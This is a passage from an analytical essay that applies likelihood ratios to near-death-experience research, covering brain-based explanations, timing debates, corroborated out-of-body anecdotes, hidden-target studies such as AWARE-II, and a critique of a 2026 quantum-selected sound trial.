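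Pehlivanova and Greyson make a different objection, that hallucinations caused by neurological problems usually involve only one sense, whereas people who nearly died may remember seeing, hearing, smelling and touching. The Liège researchers do not seem to have answered this directly. But in *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’*, Martial, Fritz, Gosseries and colleagues (2025) told two other critics that near-death experiences fit the standard psychiatric definition of a hallucination, a perception that seems real but has no external stimulus. They added that immersive imagery, strong emotion and distorted time are common in other hallucinatory states. The definition does little to answer the objection, because it assumes that nothing external was there to perceive. The comparison with other states is a better answer, and dreams show that a brain can combine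 several senses without any input from them.

Fainting is the closest comparison to cardiac arrest because it also cuts the brain's blood supply. Researchers at Liège made healthy volunteers faint while recording their EEGs, and some volunteers had near-death-like experiences. Martial and colleagues report that richer experiences came with more slow-wave activity in areas including the temporoparietal junction. According to the University of Liège's *Publication in NeuroImage*, brain activity also became more complex, especially in the precuneus, which contributes to self-awareness, and in the right parietal cortex.

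Critics reply that fainting differs from cardiac arrest. Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel (2025), in *Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain*, point out that fast and slow brain waves occurred together in the volunteers who fainted, while in cardiac arrest the fast waves disappear before the slow ones. Their argument is reasonable for a patient whose heart stopped several minutes ago. It has less force for the first few seconds of an arrest, when the patient is also losing consciousness because blood has stopped reaching the brain.

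They also favour the view that the brain filters or transmits consciousness, so that disturbing the brain lets more through. If so, the fainting volunteers and the people on DMT might have glimpsed something real. But then people can have such a glimpse without coming close to death, and a report from someone who nearly died is no longer special. The volunteers' brains were also still working, so their experiences are not surprising if the brain produces the mind.

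### Activity in dying brains

In 2013 the neuroscientist Jimo Borjigin and her colleagues at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of nine rats while recording from electrodes inside their skulls. Within 30 seconds of the arrest, before the EEG went flat, they saw a surge of gamma waves, rapid oscillations above about 30 cycles a second. The waves were synchronized across the brain, and communication between its front and back seemed to increase. They concluded that the dying brain might be capable of heightened mental activity, and that this could help explain why near-death experiences seem realer than real.

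Angeli-Faez and colleagues repeat an objection that Greyson and others made at the time. Gamma waves supplied more than half of the total EEG power at the peak of the surge, compared with less than 5% in waking rats, but total power had collapsed. If total power falls from 100 units to 4 while the gamma share rises from 5% to 50%, gamma power drops from 5 units to 2. So calling these brains hyperaroused is misleading. The objection is weaker against the finding about coordination, since faint signals can still be well coordinated.

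Borjigin's group later examined four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. Two of them had gamma surges, and their brains showed increased connectivity in an area towards the back that some neuroscientists consider the minimum needed for conscious perception. In *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain*, the university's announcement of the 2023 study, Malcom connected the findings with reports of white light and dead relatives. But all four patients died, as Live Science's *Surges of activity in the dying human brain* points out, so nobody can say whether they experienced anything like that.

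There are other reasons for caution. Angeli-Faez and colleagues note that the surges in such patients came before the heart stopped, while oxygen was falling gradually, and that some of the patients had a history of epilepsy. Gamma activity can also increase in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when people report no experience, and forehead muscles can produce electrical signals that look like it. A 2017 study found surges in half of the patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, but in none of those who had been pronounced dead before the withdrawal.

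These recordings therefore provide little evidence about how often a dying brain produces a near-death experience, but they do undermine the idea that brain activity always declines smoothly as death approaches. Someone who put the base rate close to zero because they assumed such a decline should raise their estimate somewhat.

### The Liège resuscitation room

To connect brain activity with an experience, researchers have to record patients who survive and can describe what they remember. Martial's team at Liège has tried to do this in a resuscitation room. In *Exploring (Dis)connected Consciousness Episodes Among Unresponsive Patients in the Resuscitation Room*, Fritz, Ancion and colleagues describe a plan to enrol 201 patients who appeared unconscious. The team recorded six EEG channels and brain oxygen levels, presented unexpected images and sounds, and interviewed survivors within three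 days and again after two and six months.

Not all the patients had a cardiac arrest. Some were sedated or on a ventilator. Scientific American described a man who giggled nervously while a doctor fitted his EEG cap, before the medical team anaesthetized him and shocked his heart back into a normal rhythm.

In the first results, six of seven patients survived, and two of the six reported a near-death experience. For one patient, Fritz and colleagues divided a 58-minute recording into ten parts and found faster and more complex activity in the second and third. They suggested that the experience might have happened then. This is only a guess, because they had ten parts to choose from and no independent evidence of when the experience happened.

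Martial described the larger results in Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* (2026). The team had followed 180 patients, 12 of whom had near-death experiences. According to the preliminary analysis, the brain activity of those 12 was more complex than that of the other patients, and more complex even than that of people who are awake. Measures of complexity roughly capture how varied and unpredictable brain activity is, and they are usually low in coma and high under psychedelics.

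The study was unpublished when Martial gave that interview in April 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared by early December. If the finding holds up, it will be the first good evidence of what the brain is doing in patients who go on to report near-death experiences. It would support the brain explanation, since there is no obvious reason for brain activity to become more complex after the mind has left the body. But 12 is a small number, and the patients may have differed in other ways, such as medication. *Near-Death Experience During Emergency Ketamine Use* (Fritz, 2025) reports an emergency care case involving ketamine, which can cause similar experiences by itself. The full paper will need to compare patients who received similar drugs and had similar injuries.

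The 12 cases are 6.7% of the 180, but this is not a reliable base rate either, because Martial did not say in the interview how many of the 180 survived or could answer questions.

Martial said that people's memories changed within days or weeks. A patient might wake up and not mention leaving their body, but report it two months later. *Decades of Research Suggest Near-Death Experiences Can Leave Eerie Memories* (Starr, 2026) summarizes earlier research that seems to conflict with this. Greyson asked 72 people to repeat a questionnaire they had first completed in the 1980s, and their answers had hardly changed after about 20 years. A later study of 19 intensive care patients also found little change after a year, though only 11 of them completed the follow-up.

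The results are compatible if the memory forms over the first few weeks and then settles. The stories of Greyson's participants may have settled before they first answered his questionnaire, so we can't learn much from their consistency about those early weeks. If Martial's finding is right, a report collected months after a cardiac arrest may include features that the patient did not remember at first. The later version might be the accurate one, because a confused patient can take time to recover a memory, but it might also be a reconstruction.

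Pehlivanova and Greyson think lasting memories distinguish near-death experiences from hallucinations, which people quickly forget. In one study that Starr describes, 122 people rated their memories of near-death experiences as richer than their memories of real events from the same period. In another, 25 people included nearly three times as much detail in accounts of their near-death experiences as in accounts of other memories. But a vivid memory need not come from perceiving something real. Noradrenaline strengthens memories, and doctors often give adrenaline or noradrenaline during resuscitation. Martial and colleagues also cite a test in which coma survivors with near-death experiences were more prone to illusory recollection than other coma survivors. Such vivid memories in an injured brain may be surprising whatever the explanation, but they favour survival only if a departing mind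 would be better at leaving them there.

### Before, during or after the arrest

Angeli-Faez and two colleagues make the strongest argument against the brain explanation, which is that near-death experiences happen when the brain cannot support consciousness. One of those colleagues, the Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel, led the 2001 study of 344 patients. They write that in monitored cardiac arrests, the faster brain waves associated with being awake disappeared after an average of 6.5 seconds, and the EEG was flat within 10 to 30 seconds. In the Dutch study, the arrests associated with near-death experiences lasted two to eight minutes. If an experience occurred in the middle of such an arrest, it would be hard to explain by ordinary brain activity.

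A report alone, however, does not show when the experience happened. A patient who remembers a light and a dead aunt may have had the experience as she was losing consciousness, during the arrest, or as she was recovering. Angeli-Faez and colleagues try to rule out the first and last.

They argue that the experience did not happen before the arrest because nothing would have triggered it yet, and because patients who were still awake should remember what was happening around them when their hearts stopped, which most do not. The first argument does not rule out an experience in the seconds between the heart stopping and the brain shutting down, since the trigger has already occurred by then. The second holds only if someone absorbed in a near-death experience would keep noticing the room. Martial and colleagues think of these experiences as disconnected from the surroundings, as dreams are.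 A patient could also remember the experience and forget the moments before it.

An experience after the arrest is harder to exclude. Angeli-Faez and colleagues note that the brain's electrical activity may take hours or days to return to normal, and they present this as a reason to doubt that the brain supports rich experiences during that time. But a recovery that slow would also leave hours or days in which a patient could have one. The brain becomes able to support dreams and confused thoughts at some point between a flat EEG and full wakefulness. Martial and colleagues cite experimenters who, based on recordings from inside rodents' neurons, suggested that near-death experiences are likelier to occur during this slow recovery than during the resuscitation itself.

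Angeli-Faez and colleagues also report that near-death experiences were about equally common after short and long periods of unconsciousness in the Dutch study. A study of dialysis patients likewise found no significant difference by depth of coma or by whether altered consciousness lasted more than a day. Angeli-Faez and colleagues conclude that near-death experiences are associated with longer unresponsiveness, but neither study found this. If anything, these results fit poorly with the theory that a longer shutdown gives the mind more time away from the body.

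The Liège researchers do not seem to have published a reply to this review. Their nearest answer is in *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’*, where they argue that a flat EEG is a poor guide to activity deep in the brain, and that some people remain aware of their surroundings when they look unconscious, including under general anaesthesia. It is therefore risky to infer that someone is unconscious because they are not moving. Their argument is less persuasive for a brain that has lost its blood supply, since the deeper structures suffer too.

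Resuscitation may also restore some brain activity before the heart recovers. Parnia's hospital study recorded organized EEG rhythms during prolonged resuscitation, and the follow-up analysis *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness* (2026) examines whether this activity can return once the brain gets enough oxygen. Parnia told Scientific American that the brain is "quite robust" when deprived of oxygen. Angeli-Faez and colleagues reply that nobody has linked these rhythms to a remembered experience, and that chest compressions may have contaminated the recordings.

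Martial hypothesizes that near-death experiences happen just before or just after the arrest, but she told Nautilus that the timing was still not clear. To show that an experience happened during the shutdown, a researcher would need a detail that fixes the time, such as a remark the patient could only have heard then. For bare reports, which lack such a detail, the timing argument mostly assumes that the experience happened during the shutdown, but it might have happened when the brain could support it.

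### A reasonable figure for a bare report

Reports from patients who did not have a cardiac arrest give a rough base rate for near-death experiences. 15% of patients reported one after a long stay in intensive care, as did 3% after traumatic brain injury. Angeli-Faez and colleagues emphasize that in Greyson's 2003 study of 1,595 heart patients, 10% of those who had a cardiac arrest reported one, compared with only 1% of those with other serious heart conditions.

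The contrast among heart patients shows that something about cardiac arrest matters, but not what. An arrest brings a patient closer to death and also deprives the brain of much more blood, so both hypotheses allow for a higher rate after an arrest. The intensive care figure suggests that severe illness and its treatment can produce these experiences quite often even when the heart has not stopped, though sedatives and delirium may make those patients a poor comparison.

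A base rate of 5% to 20% seems reasonable on this evidence. How many reports survival would add depends on how much credence someone gives to versions of survival in which the mind leaves early and returns with memories. A figure of 1 in 17 is fairly generous, because in the earlier example, where 45% of patients would report an experience on that version, someone would have to give it a sixth of their credence in survival. With a figure of 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 at a base rate of 5% and 1.04 at 20%.

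So a ratio between 1 and about 1.3 is a fair estimate for most bare reports, though someone who finds the evidence from fainting and drugs less convincing could put it at 2. Someone who thinks that departing minds would return with nothing to report could also defend a ratio slightly below 1. Ayer's report belongs at the low end because few theories of the afterlife predict an experience like his, in which he had to mend space by waving his watch.

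### Survivors with nothing to report

Anyone who accepts a ratio above 1 for a report also has to accept a ratio below 1 for its absence. Suppose, as in the opening example, that survival predicts reports from 20% of cardiac arrest survivors and extinction predicts them from 15%. A report multiplies the odds of survival by 0.20 / 0.15, or 1.33. The absence of a report multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.85, or 0.94.

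A hypothetical nurse gives life after death a 2% chance and is about to interview one patient. She thinks the patient has a 20% chance of reporting a near-death experience if there is life after death and a 15% chance if there isn't. A report should raise her credence to 2.65%, and no report should lower it to 1.88%. She expects a report with a probability of 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.15, or 15.1%, and no report with a probability of 84.9%. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible credences average exactly 2%.

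This holds for any figures she might choose. If she expected her credence to be higher after the interview whatever the patient said, she should already have raised it. If a report would raise her credence, silence has to lower it, though by less because silence is more probable.

The smaller update is easy to overlook because a patient who remembers nothing has no story to tell. But in this example, if each patient counted as separate evidence, five such patients would slightly more than cancel out one report.

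### Whether amnesia explains the silence

A defender of survival can reply that the patients who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it. This is plausible, since cardiac arrest injures the brain and sedatives can suppress memory.

But amnesia does not make silence neutral evidence. Suppose that everyone has a near-death experience if survival is true, and that 80% then forget it. The probability of a report is still 20%, since that figure already accounts for forgetting, and the probability of silence is still 80%. If 15% would report an experience if extinction is true, the likelihood ratio for silence is still 0.94 (80% / 85%), which counts slightly against survival.

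Silence would have no effect only if it were equally probable on both hypotheses. But if the probability of silence were 85% on both, the probability of a report would be 15% on both, and a report would have no effect either. This is true whatever the rate of forgetting, because every patient in the example either gives a report or does not.

What amnesia can do is make some patients' silence less informative than others'. Suppose that among heavily sedated patients, survival predicts reports from 4% and extinction from 3%. Among patients with little sedation, the figures are 40% and 30%. A report has the same ratio of 1.33 in both groups, but silence does not:

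| Patient | Ratio for a report | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily sedated | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| Little sedation | 1.33 | 0.86 |

The nurse can almost disregard a heavily sedated patient who remembers nothing, but she should give more weight to one who reports nothing despite good conditions for remembering. If defenders of survival think that nearly everyone visits an afterlife and that drugs erase the memory, they should expect reports to become much more common as sedation decreases. Extinction allows for the same pattern if drugs also erase memories of hallucinations, so finding it would not support survival much. Failing to find it would count against the defenders' explanation for the missing reports.

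Researchers may eventually identify some forgotten experiences. In PsyPost's *Scientists use fainting to uncover new insights into the neuroscience of consciousness*, Martial hopes that EEG markers will help doctors detect conscious experiences without relying only on memory. If a reliable marker appeared in many patients who later remembered nothing, amnesia would explain many of the missing reports. But the marker would be a pattern of activity in a working brain, so finding it would also strengthen the case that the brain had produced the forgotten experiences.

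## Reports of events the patient could not have perceived

A failing brain might produce a light, a feeling of peace or a meeting with a dead aunt whether or not there is an afterlife, so a report of these experiences alone should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is much harder to explain how a failing brain could learn what was happening in the next room. If a patient describes an event there and someone else confirms it, the ratio could be far larger.

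Suppose a hospital chooses one of 100 pictures at random and leaves it face up on top of a tall cabinet. A patient whose heart stopped in that room says she floated to the ceiling and saw a picture of a giraffe, and a nurse confirms that the picture shows a giraffe. If patients could see from up there, she might name the right picture half the time. Otherwise, she would name it by luck one time in 100. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.01, or 50, in favour of paranormal perception, meaning accurate awareness of events by some route other than the known senses.

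But suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody mentioned the giraffe where she could hear it. Without paranormal perception she would then name the picture with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, and the ratio drops to about 8. Baker-Hytch recommends the same method of weighting each ordinary explanation by its probability and adding up the results. Aliens beaming the picture into her brain would add almost nothing to the total, because they are so improbable, even though they would explain her success perfectly. Overhearing adds much more, because patients do sometimes overhear things.

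These ratios are for paranormal perception. The ratio for survival will usually be smaller, since a living brain might conceivably be clairvoyant.

### Pam Reynolds

The best-known corroborated report comes from Pam Reynolds, an American who had surgery in 1991 for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, deep in her brain. Her surgeons cooled her body drastically and stopped her circulation to work on the artery. Baker-Hytch writes that doctors monitored her brain by three methods, which detected none of the usual signs of consciousness. When she woke, she described a vivid near-death experience in which she had watched the operation from above, and the surgeons confirmed most of the details.

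Baker-Hytch presents the case as evidence that people can be conscious without a working brain. Whether it is depends on when the patient perceived the things she got right. The most famous details are a bone saw that looked like an electric toothbrush and a woman's remark that the patient's blood vessels were too small. Both come from the early part of the operation, when she was under general anaesthetic but her surgeons had not yet stopped her circulation. Her encounter with the light and her dead relatives may have come later, while her brain was inactive, but no confirmed detail shows that it did. So the case does not establish consciousness without a working brain, though she might still have perceived things paranormally under anaesthetic.

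Reynolds might have heard the saw and the remark. *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death* (Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Society of Anesthesiologists task force's estimate that one or two patients in every thousand have some awareness under general anaesthesia. Defenders of the case reply that Reynolds was wearing moulded earphones that played loud clicks, which her doctors used to monitor her brainstem. The clicks would have made overhearing difficult but not impossible. The saw in particular could have remained audible, because it was cutting into her skull and bone conducts sound.

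Her account also did not appear in print until 1998, so she had years to learn about the instruments. The surgeons could confirm that her description was accurate, but not how she learned the details. A pure guess is a poor explanation, because few people would expect a bone saw to look like a toothbrush. A correct guess would be much less remarkable if she had heard a high-pitched whine, since that might well lead someone to imagine a small hand-held tool like a dentist's drill.

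The British magazine The Skeptic introduced Hall's (2026) article, *Pam Reynolds, and putting 'out-of-body experiences' to the scientific test*, with the claim that scientists had "proved otherwise". That is too strong, since nobody can now prove how Reynolds knew what she knew. Hearing could explain the details, but a reader who finds this only moderately plausible can still give the case a likelihood ratio above 1.

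### The leg in the yellow bag

Baker-Hytch thinks the most interesting cases are those in which neither the patient nor the staff treating her could have perceived the event. One of his three examples comes from Jean-Jacques Charbonnier, an anaesthetist in Toulouse. A woman woke from a general anaesthetic and described her own operation as if she had watched it from the ceiling. She also described an amputation in the next operating theatre, where she said she had seen staff put the leg in a yellow bag. Charbonnier checked and found that surgeons had amputated a leg there while she was unconscious.

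She could not have heard the amputation through the wall, but she could have learned about it from a single remark by hospital staff, who know about operations they cannot see. Baker-Hytch rules out the staff seeing or hearing the amputation, but does not rule out that someone told them about it. She might also have met the other patient, or heard about him, before her own operation. Yellow is the usual colour for bags of infectious medical waste in France and many other countries, so a person who knew about the amputation could easily have imagined the right bag.

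Baker-Hytch argues that later embellishment is unlikely, because the woman told her story as soon as she woke and Charbonnier checked it soon afterwards. This would be a strong reply if someone had written down her words before Charbonnier checked them, but he mentions no such record in the passage Baker-Hytch quotes. We know she spoke immediately only because Charbonnier later said so, and his memory could also have changed. He might have learned about the yellow bag while checking her story and later remembered it as part of what she told him.

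Baker-Hytch adds that doctors have little reason to lie about such things, since colleagues may ridicule them. That seems right, but they can still be honestly mistaken. Charbonnier has written popular books about evidence for an afterlife, and a believer can misremember a story in a way that supports his beliefs, just as a skeptic can forget one that conflicts with his.

A lucky guess is the least plausible explanation of the story as told. Still, once we know what matched, we can easily overestimate how unlikely a match was. Charbonnier would have been equally impressed if the patient had described a birth on the floor above or a quarrel in the corridor. If 20 such events were happening, and she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing each one, her chance of describing at least one would be about 2%.

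The other two examples have similar strengths and weaknesses. A patient in Hartford, Connecticut, told a nurse that she had risen above the hospital and seen a red shoe on the roof, and a doctor later came back with one. The published story is the nurse's memory of what the patient told her and what the doctor later showed her. In the third case, a man called Howard said he had floated through the ceiling of an intensive care unit and seen mannequins in hospital beds, and there was a training centre for nurses upstairs. This would be hard to guess, but new nurses spent days training there, so people at his bedside could easily have mentioned it.

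### Whether luck needs a thousand forgotten misses

A skeptic might say that patients describe all kinds of things and we hear only about the ones who happen to be right. Baker-Hytch replies that if a report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting every detail right by luck, then for every correct report there should be about 1,000 equally detailed ones that were wrong and have been ignored or forgotten. He thinks hospital studies rule out that many wrong reports.

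The arithmetic is roughly right for a large number of cases but too strict for a single case, because a lucky hit can come early. The chance of at least one hit is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000.

There are also many more chances for a lucky match than any hospital study covers. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, put the number of cardiac arrests in the United States at 350,000 to 750,000 a year, with about 10% of patients surviving. That is roughly 50,000 survivors a year. If 10% of them have a near-death experience, a quarter of those feel that they leave their bodies, and a tenth of those describe something specific enough to check, there will be 125 checkable reports a year, or 3,750 over 30 years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by luck, we should expect about four lucky matches.

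So luck could explain a few striking American cases, but not dozens, and Baker-Hytch is right that skeptics cannot rely on it alone. But his calculation requires inaccurate reports only because it assumes that luck is the ordinary explanation for accurate ones. A patient who overhears a conversation gets the details right because she heard them, so her accurate report does not imply that 1,000 other patients were wrong. If one or two patients in every thousand have some awareness under anaesthetic, there will be 1,000 to 2,000 such patients per million operations. Even if only 1% of them experienced what they heard as a scene viewed from the ceiling, that would be 10 to 20 accurate stories.

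### Hospital counts and published collections

To learn how often patients are right, we need studies that question everyone, including those whose stories turn out to be wrong. Baker-Hytch relies on two. In the Dutch study that van Lommel led, 15 of the 344 survivors had an out-of-body experience. Baker-Hytch says that one of the 15 gave an account that staff checked and found accurate, and that the other accounts were too vague to check or described things staff could not verify. In AWARE, which Parnia led and published in 2014, 101 survivors completed interviews and nine had a near-death experience. Two of the nine described events around them, and the researchers confirmed one account in detail.

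If luck were the only ordinary explanation, and each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, the chance of a confirmed match among two accounts would be 0.2%. The studies therefore count against pure luck, as Baker-Hytch says, but they support paranormal perception less than his summary suggests. The Dutch case seems to be the man who knew where a nurse had put his dentures. Van Lommel's team took it from a nurse's account during the pilot phase, so it should not be counted among the 344. The AWARE patient whose account was confirmed described the use of an automated defibrillator, which speaks its instructions aloud. He may have been conscious for longer than doctors would expect, which would be an interesting finding, but he could have heard the machine in the ordinary way.

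Baker-Hytch also cites a review by Janice Miner Holden, who collected 107 cases in which someone could have checked what the patient claimed to perceive. Of these, 100 (93%) had no known error, six contained at least one mistake, and one was completely wrong.

This figure describes published cases, which come from a worldwide pool of unknown size, so it doesn't measure how often patients are right. For example, 1,000 patients might describe their surroundings, with 50 right and 950 wrong. If half of the accurate accounts are published but only two of the inaccurate ones, then 25 of the 27 published accounts, or 93%, will be accurate, even though 95% of the patients were wrong.

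Holden tried to limit this selection effect by using only systematic studies and anecdotes from before Moody's 1975 book. Her cut-off date excludes people who were imitating Moody's stories. It does less to capture inaccurate reports, because a doctor in 1950 had no more reason than a doctor today to publish a patient's mistaken description. The problem is worse for *The Self Does Not Die*, the Dutch compendium from which Baker-Hytch takes many of his cases. Its compilers accept a case only if another person directly confirms it, so the book doesn't show how many reports fail that test.

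Mistaken memories turn up when researchers record what everyone remembers. One patient whom Ross and colleagues interviewed after heart surgery remembered a nurse trying three times to draw blood from his left wrist. He asked the nurse, who said she had not tried at all. Without the study, probably no one would have published that story.

### Hidden-target tests

A hidden-target test, which uses an image visible only from the ceiling, avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers choose the image beforehand, so they know the odds of a lucky guess, and they record misses as well as hits. People in the room can't give the image away if none of them knows which one is on display.

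Holden reviewed six such studies, and none produced a hit. According to Baker-Hytch, fewer than 30 near-death experiences occurred in the rooms with targets, fewer than half of those patients had an out-of-body experience, and most of that smaller group never saw the room from a suitable position. On these figures, at most six patients could have seen a target.

For the AWARE study, Parnia's team installed shelves holding images that faced the ceiling. The study covered 2,060 cardiac arrests, most of them in rooms without a shelf. Two patients described events around them, and both had their arrests in rooms without a shelf. One of these accounts was confirmed, but that patient had no image to see, so the failure to mention one isn't evidence either way.

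In AWARE-II, Parnia's later 25-hospital study, researchers placed a tablet computer near the patient that displayed one of ten images, while headphones played the names of three fruits. *Comments on the Results of the AWARE II Study* (Agudo, Fulco and Rivas, 2024) points out that six of the 28 patients interviewed had near-death experiences, and none of the six recalled the image or the words.

The publicity for AWARE-II made the study sound more dramatic. In *New evidence indicates patients recall death experiences after cardiac arrest* (2023), the publisher announced that some patients had clear memories of death and "had brain patterns while unconscious linked to thought and memory". Greyson (2024) notes in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity* that these were different patients, since nobody with such EEG activity reported a conscious experience from the arrest. He infers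 that the activity is not a marker of conscious experience, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for this because there were so few survivors to compare.

Ross and colleagues, a team that includes Parnia, then studied patients having planned operations. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient to below about 20 °C and stop the circulation, much as Reynolds's surgeons did. These patients are far more likely to survive than people who have an unexpected cardiac arrest. In an earlier questionnaire of 70 people who had undergone such operations, some could describe the operating room and its staff.

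The team recruited 36 patients and used the same sort of tablet and headphones. The headphones first played "apple, pear, banana" five minutes after circulation stopped and repeated the words every five minutes. The tablet worked properly in 29 operations. Researchers interviewed 35 patients, typically six days later, and none remembered an image or the words. Three had other memories from around the operation. One recalled a conversation with God about whether to go to the good place or the bad place, but none of the three described looking down at the operating table.

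When the interviewers asked the 35 patients for the first three fruits that came to mind, three named apple, pear and banana. Ross and colleagues suggest that these patients may have learned the words without remembering them. But the study had no comparison group, and these are very common fruits. If one person in 12 would name those three anyway, we should expect about three such answers from 35 people. Even if the three patients did learn the words, they probably heard them through the headphones, and one of them showed slow brain waves while the circulation was stopped.

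### What a miss is worth

Suppose that patients who report looking down from the ceiling really can see the room, and that they notice the target half the time. A patient who reports looking down but fails to identify the target counts against paranormal perception with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The chance of a lucky guess doesn't change this ratio. With ten possible images, she would miss with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if she could see and 0.9 if she could not, and 0.45 / 0.9 = 1/2. A hit would have a probability of 0.55 if she could see and 0.1 if she could not, for a ratio of 5.5.

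If five such patients each missed, the odds would halve five times, to 1/32 of their starting value. Someone who began with a 10% credence in this kind of perception would end at about 0.3%.

The 1/32 applies to the claim that views from the ceiling are generally genuine. A defender might say that only one in ten is genuine and the rest are hallucinations. Each miss would then have a ratio of 0.95, and five misses would reduce the odds by less than a quarter. But a defender who says this should also trust any one patient's view from the ceiling much less.

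Very few patients have met the condition of looking down on a place where there was a target:

| Test | Near-death experiences | Patients who could have looked down on a target | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier studies | Fewer than 30 | At most 6 | 0 |
| AWARE | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| AWARE-II | 6 | At most 1 | 0 |
| Deep hypothermic arrest | 1 (possible) | 0 | 0 |

The figure for AWARE-II is an upper limit because Ross and colleagues say that 2% of survivors remembered seeing and hearing the events of their arrest, which would be one person. If the true total for all the tests is seven, the misses would cut the odds to 1/128 of their earlier value, but if it is zero, the odds would not change. Baker-Hytch calls the failures "some evidence" against paranormal perception and says that dozens of patients who floated up and missed the target would be powerful evidence. That is a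 fair reading, but finding that many patients would take a long time. If the 567 arrests in AWARE-II produced one suitable patient, finding five would require about 2,800 arrests.

### The quantum trial of 2026

In March 2026, Escolà-Gascón and colleagues reported in the journal The Innovation that cardiac arrest survivors could recognize sounds played while their hearts were stopped, but only if a quantum computer had selected the sounds in a particular way.

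Thirteen hospitals in Britain and Spain monitored about 15,000 patients at high risk of cardiac arrest. Of these, 2,418 had an arrest, 677 survived, and 142 entered the final analysis. Two minutes after the heart stopped, a laptop began to play up to five 20-second sounds. After recovering, patients listened to ten sounds, five of which the laptop had played, and said which they thought they had heard. Guessing would give an average score of 5 out of 10.

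The selection used qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, each of which gives a 0 or a 1 when measured. The laptop would play a sound for a 1 but not for a 0. For two of the groups the qubits were entangled, meaning their results were correlated in a way that no ordinary shared instructions could explain. The control group's qubits were independent.

| Sounds | Selection | Patients | Average score |
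|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sounds, such as waves and birdsong | Entangled qubits | 47 | 6.68 |
| New melodies | Entangled qubits | 49 | 6.00 |
| New melodies | Independent qubits | 46 | 4.94 |

The trial's strengths are its random assignment, its numerical score, its use of unplayed sounds to check for false memories, and its sample, which was five times as large as that of the AWARE-II interviews. Chance in the assignment is also a poor explanation of the result, because if the three groups had been equally good at recognizing the sounds, differences this large would occur in about one in a million trials.

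But the sounds came from an ordinary speaker in the room. Patients who recognized them may have heard them, perhaps because chest compressions were supplying their brains with some blood. Even if run perfectly, the trial could not distinguish paranormal perception from ordinary hearing.

Some patients may also have heard the sounds after their hearts restarted. Five 20-second sounds take 100 seconds, so a full set would finish 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the heart stopped. The trial included arrests as short as two minutes. Anyone revived between those times either missed some of the sounds or heard them while recovering.

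The control group raises another problem. These 46 patients had the same kind of melodies played through the same kind of speaker, and they scored no better than chance. If minds in general could perceive the room during a cardiac arrest, or if the patients were simply hearing the speaker, the control group should have done well too. The pattern fits only the researchers' special theory, which is that entanglement during the selection leaves a hidden order in the sequence of sounds and the mind responds to it. But by the time a laptop plays a melody, the selection is just a list of zeros and ones. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues agree that nothing about the sounds themselves was quantum, and say they cannot rule out other explanations.

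The selection also seems unlikely to have produced the test they describe, in which every patient had heard exactly five sounds out of ten. Ten independent qubits give exactly five 1s only about a quarter of the time. Ten qubits entangled in the basic way they describe would all give the same result, so the laptop would play all ten sounds or none, although the researchers added random adjustments to vary this. If one method tended to play more than half the sounds, patients inclined to answer "yes" would score above 5 without remembering anything.

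The blinding was also weaker than it sounds. Patients and researchers did not know who was in which group, but the resuscitation team could hear whether the laptop was playing waves or a melody, and an assistant in each hospital managed the assignments. A careless hint before the memory test could have raised a patient's score. Scores were also higher for natural sounds than for new melodies, as one might expect if familiarity influenced people's guesses.

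Outsiders cannot easily investigate any of this. The hospitals, all run by Catholic religious orders, took part anonymously, and the data are available only on request. The paper also shows signs of carelessness. Its abstract links stronger near-death experiences to a marker of the brain's ability to form new connections, but its discussion reports no such link. In the accepted manuscript, Escolà-Gascón and colleagues wrote that 11% to 22% of the general population had reported a near-death experience. The published version gives the same figures, with the same citation, as the share of studies that report distressing near-death experiences.

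The trial's striking result needs follow-up, but no independent replication or detailed published criticism seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Psi Encyclopedia entry *Álex Escolà-Gascón* describes the trial's lead author as a professor of applied mathematics who is much involved in parapsychology, and credits him with emphasizing follow-up debate over striking results. Mroczkowski and Malozemoff's *Quantum Misuse in Psychic Literature* (2019) had earlier warned more generally of a growing misuse of quantum physics in writing on psychic phenomena, including near-death experiences.

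In presenting the trial, Escolà-Gascón and colleagues make "no scientific claim regarding the existence of life after death". They write that theories like theirs cannot determine whether consciousness continues after death or whether the brain has some unknown way of getting information.

### How possible error limits a single result

The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of getting the result by chance if the trial worked as described. A skeptic's estimate of how probable the result was also has to include the probability that the trial did not work as described, for instance because of a faulty scoring key, a talkative nurse or a mistake in the data. The figure therefore does not justify a likelihood ratio of a million.

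Suppose that paranormal perception would make some result certain. Without it, the result could come about through an unnoticed error or, if there was no such error, by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the total probability of those two routes:

| Chance that an unnoticed error would produce the result | Ratio if coincidence is 1 in 1,000 | Ratio if coincidence is 1 in a million |
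|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.9 | 10 |

Once an error is more probable than a coincidence, making a coincidence less probable hardly strengthens the evidence. If the chance of error is 1 in 10, the ratio cannot exceed 10, no matter how many patients take part or how improbable a coincidence becomes. The quantum trial's chance of error seems higher than that, given the problems with its design. Its ratio for paranormal perception is lower still, because paranormal perception does not predict that the control group would fail.

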